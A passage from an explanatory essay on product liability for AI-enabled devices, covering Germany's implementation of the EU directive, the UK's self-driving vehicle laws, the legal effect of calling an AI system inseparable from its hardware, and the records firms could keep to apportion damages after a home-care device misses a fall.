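Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its version on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Disclosure had been the most disputed point. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a hearing where a business association wanted better protection of trade secrets, while a consumer organisation criticised the lack of disclosure by third parties.

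Parliament then allowed German courts to order disclosure from firms that are not defendants, such as the chip supplier, and added an expert review procedure to protect trade secrets. But a firm that is not a defendant can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and A&O Shearman explains that its refusal does not create a presumption that the product is defective. The resident might therefore learn more by also suing the chip maker, if she has enough evidence to make a claim against it plausible.

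### One responsible company for a self-driving car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a responsible company to be named before any accident happens. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the carmaker or the software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The company cannot avoid its duties to the regulator by arguing that a supplier's sensor was at fault. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives.

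An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident but doesn't have to find a defect. That leaves the insurer to separate the causes, which it can usually do better because it has more money, engineers and time than the victim.

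This approach suits cars because they already need authorisation and insurance. Requiring both for every AI device in a home would be expensive. It may be excessive for a talking alarm clock, but it seems more reasonable for a device that decides whether to call an ambulance. The EU directive achieves part of the same result by making the manufacturer liable for the whole product, but the resident has to bring a claim and show at least that a defect is likely.

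### Calling a product inseparable

Under EU law, claiming that an AI system and its hardware form a single system will probably do more harm than good to the company that sells the finished product. A supplier might hope the claim would protect it in court because nobody can prove which part failed. But the EU's recitals treat a component as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer presents it as part of the product, even if another firm supplies it. For example, if a smart television is advertised as including a video app that the customer has to download from another company, the television's maker remains liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker, even if the defects arose after the sale.

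Calling the home-care device a single system would therefore make it harder for the company to deny responsibility for any part of it. The claim also helps the resident argue that the case is too complex for ordinary proof. If the company pays her and then wants a contribution from the chip maker, it has to show that the chip was defective. The chip maker's lawyers could reply by quoting the company's advertisement that nobody can separate the AI from its hardware.

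The suppliers of the parts may gain from the same claim. The model developer and the chip maker can both argue that their parts worked and that the defect arose from the company's decision to combine them. They lose this advantage if they sell the finished product themselves.

The company could use a claim of unity against people who repair or modify the device. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and resells it counts as its manufacturer, but can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. If a repair shop replaces the microphone in an ordinary device and resells it, the shop can point out that the fault was in the model. But if every component affects every other, as with some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit, the shop may be unable to identify any unaffected part. An ordinary repair does not count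 as a substantial modification, so the company's argument would work only for larger changes. A court should still ask the company for evidence that the parts are inseparable.

The company could also argue that every analog device is different, so a defect in one doesn't prove a defect in the others. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That inference is less convincing when each device has learned separately than when the devices are identical. Even so, the defect could be a shared design that lets devices learn to ignore falls.

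### Records that separate the causes

A court can separate the causes much more easily if the companies kept suitable records before the accident.

| Record | What a court could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, adapter, compiler, driver, firmware and chip | Which combination was running that night |
| Updates, with dates and the name of whoever approved them | Who had control, and whether the fault came after a change |
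| Sounds received and the probabilities the model gave them | Whether the device heard the fall and how it classified it |
| Test results for each pairing, including sound reference parts | The values v(S) needed to divide the damages |
| Specifications and warnings that the firms exchanged | Who knew about the rounding, or could have asked |

The sound recordings are a special problem because nothing triggers a device to save the recording of a fall it misses. It would have to keep all sound for a few days before deleting it. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, a day of sound takes up about 2.8 gigabytes, so three days would fit on a cheap memory card. Many people would object to being recorded at home all day, but the company could reduce the intrusion by encrypting the recordings on the device and giving only the resident the key.

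Testing every combination can also be a lot of work. Three model versions, four drivers and two chips already make 24 combinations. The company could test each one briefly and run longer tests on those it sells. It should also include a well-understood reference model and chip, because a court cannot calculate v(S) without working parts for comparison. If a fault appeared only on some chips and with some batch sizes, as Anthropic's did, the developer would also need to record the batch size.

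In a claim against a company, the court presumes that a product is defective if EU or national law requires the product to log its operation and it cannot. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this requirement has been postponed until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the resident could rely on the presumption only if another law required the device to keep a log.

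The company cannot test the parts of an inseparable device in other pairings. It can play the same recordings to the device every month and keep the results, which would show roughly when the device began to miss falls but not which part was responsible. The company and its suppliers would do better to agree in advance how to split any damages, because after an accident they may have no evidence for deciding each party's share.
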